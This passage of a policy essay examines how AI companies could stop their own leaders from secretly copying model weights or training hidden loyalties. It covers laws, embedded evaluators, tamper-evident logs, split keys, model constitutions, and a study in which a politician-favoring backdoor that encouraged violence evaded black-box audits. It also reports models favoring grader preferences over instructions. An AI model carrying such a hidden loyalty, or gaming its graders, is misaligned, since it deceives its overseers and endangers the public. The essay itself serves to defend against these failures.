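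Suppose a security engineer finds that a founder has privately copied an unreleased model. SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. She probably qualifies, while a recruiter who overheard the founder mention the copy would not. She must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A copy on a founder's laptop might not meet that standard. But if the company's published framework had forbidden the copy, she could report a violation of the act. Leaving executives out of the framework therefore weakens not only the rule but also the protection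 of employees who might report them.

A qualifying employee can report directly to the attorney general. If the company then fires her and she shows that her report contributed to the decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. Aschenbrenner's dispute with OpenAI centered on that kind of question, but it arose before the law existed, and no court weighed the company's explanation.

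New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, largely follows California's model. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, which could supply some of the outside checking that California's law lacks. But an auditor who checked a company's conduct only against its own framework would find nothing wrong with a founder's private access if the framework didn't mention it.

Under the European Union's code of practice, which helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, signatories are expected to guard against insider threats. The measures include background checks on people who could reach unreleased weights, and training staff to recognize and report such threats. The code mainly describes top executives as responsible for managing risk, under a supervisory body such as a board. It also suggests an internal audit role to assure that body that the risk controls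 work. An auditor could reasonably test leaders' access, although the code doesn't specifically call for this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

None of these laws is known to explicitly require that access controls apply to the chief executive. A leader cannot amend a statute as she can a company policy, but her company can lobby for a different law. thezvi describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have preempted much state law. He judged it stronger than a rival federal bill in some respects and weaker in others. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's approach to regulation, complained that the compliance framework it wrote alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy has no binding provisions on internal deployment, which would include a leader's private use of a model. Dario Amodei replied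 to Calvin's criticisms at length and cited SB 53 among the things to Anthropic's credit.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 29, 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a leader could abandon it and suffer only embarrassment. Still, both companies cite it as a reason for letting evaluators in. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access."

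Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. Talks with Anthropic had reportedly begun to loosen by October 8, and a week later the company and METR had agreed on terms that were generous by industry standards.

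OpenAI announced its arrangements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest of the arrangements whose staffing is public. The table compares that arrangement with METR's work at Anthropic. A dash marks a point the companies have not publicly settled.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
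|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Length | — | Four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, evaluation results and monitoring systems |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | With employees OpenAI has approved in advance; if others reach out, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive talks |
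| Publishing | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell its team unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to thezvi. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project, a six-week review by Transluce staff of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. METR will examine misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

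Critics say this falls short of Altman's promise in September of "employee-like access." *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who pointed out that nobody can read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI fired, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise." He had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for such assessments yet, that assessors may ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

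Limits on evaluators' conversations with staff matter more for checking leaders than for checking models. Evaluators can find a model's misbehavior in training records, but if a chief executive pressured an engineer to approve a copy, her testimony might be the only evidence. She might well keep quiet if the evaluators had to inform the company before speaking with her. METR had proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. But one measure under discussion in October was to have company employees watch the embedded teams as they worked.

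The evaluators' assignments don't include checking who can open a model, as far as their public descriptions show. Apollo's tests for subversion also wouldn't obviously catch a model that a chief executive had secretly made loyal to herself, because that model would be carrying out a developer's intention. Apollo's team might notice such a loyalty while reading training data, but it would be looking for something else. The assignments could be extended to cover access controls without a new principle. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model, and those controls surely include rules about who can open the weights.

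A leader can also end the arrangement. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't remove them.

Even so, short visits can produce useful evidence. METR lists an October project in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. The same method would work for testing controls on leaders' access. Forethought recommends that a designated team try, under realistic conditions, to get into a model without guardrails and to plant a secret loyalty. With the chief executive's agreement, a tester could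 ask approvers for the weights in her name and count how many refused and how many reported the request. Those measured rates would replace the invented refusal rates in the worked example of a two-person rule, although staff would behave better than usual if they suspected a test.

### Logs, keys and fingerprints

A log binds a leader only if she cannot rewrite it, and a company can arrange this without showing the log to anyone. The software computes a hash for each entry from the entry's contents together with the hash before it:

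*hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)*

Every hour, the system sends the latest hash to someone outside the company, such as an audit firm. Suppose a founder later has an administrator delete Tuesday's record of her access. Every later hash then changes, so the chain no longer matches the hash the audit firm received on Tuesday night. The firm learns that somebody altered the log, although it has never seen an entry. This method can't detect an event the system never recorded, or a change made before the next hourly hash went out. Somebody independent still has to read the entries.

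A company can protect the weights themselves by encrypting a stored copy and splitting the key among several people so that any one share is useless. In the simplest version of a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. If the line is *y* = 42 + 7*x*, the key is 42. Three holders each get one point on the line, such as (1, 49), (2, 56) and (3, 63). Any two of them can draw the line and read off 42, but one point alone is compatible with every possible key. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around. To require *k* holders instead of two, they replace the line with a polynomial of degree *k* − 1.

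Whether a split key binds a leader depends on who holds the shares. If any three of five holders can open the weights and three of them work for the chief executive, she needs only her own staff. If outsiders hold the majority of shares, they can open the weights without the company. A better rule gives outsiders two of the five shares and requires three holders, including at least one outsider, so that neither side can act alone. A company can implement this by splitting the key twice. The rule must also cover the replacement of holders, or the chief executive could appoint a friend as the outsider.

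Split keys protect a stored copy of a model much better than a running one. A model has to be decrypted to run, so anyone who controls the machines running it may be able to copy it from memory, and a leader with an ordinary login to a helpful-only model doesn't need the key. Forethought suggests letting people use such models only through an interface that logs and monitors their use, or requiring several people's permission. It also considers whether companies should avoid training them at all, which would remove the temptation to misuse them but also deprive safety researchers of a tool they use.

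Fingerprints are meant to detect tampering. Forethought proposes hashing the weights immediately after training, storing the hash in several safe places and regularly checking that the weights still match it. But companies routinely make legitimate changes to their models, and Forethought warns that almost any further training could produce a model that breaks the published rules. Each approved change therefore needs a new fingerprint and an independent record of why the company made it. A fingerprint also can't reveal a loyalty that was already in the model when the fingerprint was taken.

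### Models that refuse their own makers

A model could itself refuse a leader's improper request. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the values the company tries to train into the model. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such efforts have always needed, which resembles Forethought's point that dictators depend on cooperation. Helping a person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is among the few things the constitution forbids absolutely.

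The constitution also says that if Claude has strong evidence that somebody at Anthropic is training it without authorization, or that the company's official processes are engaged in extreme misconduct, it should stop helping and become passive. It should not lie, sabotage the work, escape or resist being retrained. Anthropic's reason is that nobody can yet verify a model's judgment well enough to trust it to resist its developer, since a model that resisted a corrupt chief executive might also resist an honest one by mistake. As a result, a leader who controls the training can remove the refusal without the model trying to stop her.

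OpenAI's Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by their source. Developers and users can't override the highest-ranked rules, so an executive typing into ChatGPT has no more authority than any other customer. The rules also commit OpenAI to keeping humanity in control of how AI is used. But OpenAI writes the Model Spec, as Anthropic writes the constitution, and neither document requires anyone outside the company to approve a new version.

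Insiders can also easily get around both documents. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models and acknowledges that some specialized models don't fully fit it. A helpful-only model is designed not to refuse, so a leader with access to one could avoid Claude's refusals. Training also may not produce the intended values. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favor whatever they predicted the grader would prefer over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. Such a model would not reliably obey a chief executive or restrain her.

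Forethought would go further and have AI systems alert independent people when somebody asks for help with a coup. An alert could reach a director even if every person involved stayed silent. Alerts would also produce false alarms, which could expose confidential work or embarrass somebody who had asked an innocent question. Forethought thinks models used for AI research should at least refuse to help anyone get around security or insert a secret loyalty into an AI system. These refusals would be useful against a leader who depends on AI for the technical work, if she couldn't switch to a model without them.

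### What auditors of a model can miss

If a leader could retrain a model, outsiders would need a way to discover what she had trained into it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* tested how well they might do that. The researchers trained 1.5-billion-, 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open model, each on 60,237 artificial conversations. In some, a user held extreme views that would benefit a certain politician if acted on, and the model encouraged the user to act on them, even with violence. In others, the situation or the politician was different and the model refused, which taught it to limit the encouragement to the intended cases.

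The training worked at every size. The models showed the loyalty in about 70% of 200 new conversations that matched the trigger. They showed it in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the trigger, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician.

The researchers then audited the models without looking at their inner workings or training data. One technique was to ask the model about its loyalties. In others, the auditor wrote the beginning of the model's answer or of its private planning notes, dropped the chat format, or let the model write both sides of a conversation. The auditor tried each technique 30 times on each model at each level of prior knowledge.

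| What the auditors knew | Loyalty detected, across techniques and the three main models |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0% |
| The situation that triggers the loyalty | 0% |
| Which politician the model favors | 0% to 17% |

Petri, an automated auditing agent, did no better until it was told both the politician and the trigger. Even then, the results were hard to interpret, because the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits before any loyalty training.

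Knowing the politician helped a little, and an auditor at an AI company would have obvious suspects, starting with its founders. The trigger would be harder to guess. Testing 50 possible beneficiaries in 100 situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 100,000 conversations. Testing only five company leaders would take 10,000, which an automated system could run, but the right situation might not be among the 100.

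Reading the training data was more effective. The researchers diluted the harmful conversations to 12.5%, 6.25% and about 3% of the data, then had another AI model rate how concerning 100 random samples from each mixture looked. It gave its top rating to seven, five and three samples, of which five, three and one were harmful. On average, 100 samples would include about twelve, six and three harmful conversations, so the model probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. But one detection is enough to start an investigation. The researchers caution that a more sophisticated attacker might disguise the data completely.

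The experiment used small models with a crude loyalty, and auditors who could examine a model's internals might do better than these outsiders did, so it doesn't show that a leader could fool METR or Apollo. But it suggests they should ask to see the training data, because an evaluator who can talk to the model but not read that data would probably miss a narrow loyalty. A leader who controlled the data and its monitors would control the best evidence against her.

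### What the measures cost and who could remove them

Stronger controls slow legitimate work. OpenAI reported in August that meeting higher security standards in its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." Its figures for that effort are mostly about containing models, but controls that bind leaders would add further steps to some of the same systems.

The usual objection to giving outsiders a key is that they may be unreachable in an emergency. Suppose a company needs to recover its weights at night, and each of five keyholders can be reached within an hour 90% of the time. If any three will do, the chance of reaching enough of them is about 99%. If one particular outsider must be among the three, the chance falls to about 90%, and the company would be locked out for that hour one time in ten. If either of two outsiders will do, it is about 98%. Requiring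 an outsider therefore adds little risk of a lockout if more than one is acceptable. Stopping a dangerous model should need no key, so a company can let anyone on duty shut a model down while still requiring an outsider before anyone copies it.

Outsiders also create security risks. Anthropic keeps its model architecture from METR partly because evaluators may also work for other companies, and METR separates its embedded team from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. Reuters reports that AI companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. An outsider who holds one share of a key can't use it alone, but becomes a target for bribery or hacking. Widening access to everything in order to keep leaders honest would make theft easier.

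Keeping a complete record of executives' requests to an internal model also creates a legal risk, because a plaintiff's lawyer could obtain it. An honest chief executive has some reason to object, since a careless joke or a half-formed idea looks worse in a court filing than in conversation. Limiting the record to requests involving dangerous models, and letting an independent director decide who reads it, would reduce the risk without exempting her.

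Whoever runs the company can often undo the controls on herself. Forethought concedes a "real risk" that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards on the way to seizing power. It responds that a leader can't unilaterally remove some measures, such as government oversight. It also argues that safeguards are harder to abolish without a convincing excuse when they impose little burden and have a well-understood purpose. It adds that some leaders might never consider seizing power unless an easy opportunity arose, so a safeguard that removes the opportunity may work even if a determined leader could have defeated it.

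The last reply applies better to impulsive leaders than to ambitious ones, and it rests on a guess about how people come to abuse power. But a company can choose measures that alert others when someone removes them. If a founder orders the system to stop sending hashes to the audit firm, the firm notices within the hour. If she dismisses an outside keyholder whose contract requires notice to the board, the directors find out before she has opened anything. She could still go ahead, as Altman's return in 2023 suggests a popular leader might, but the audit firm or the directors would know and could ask her why.
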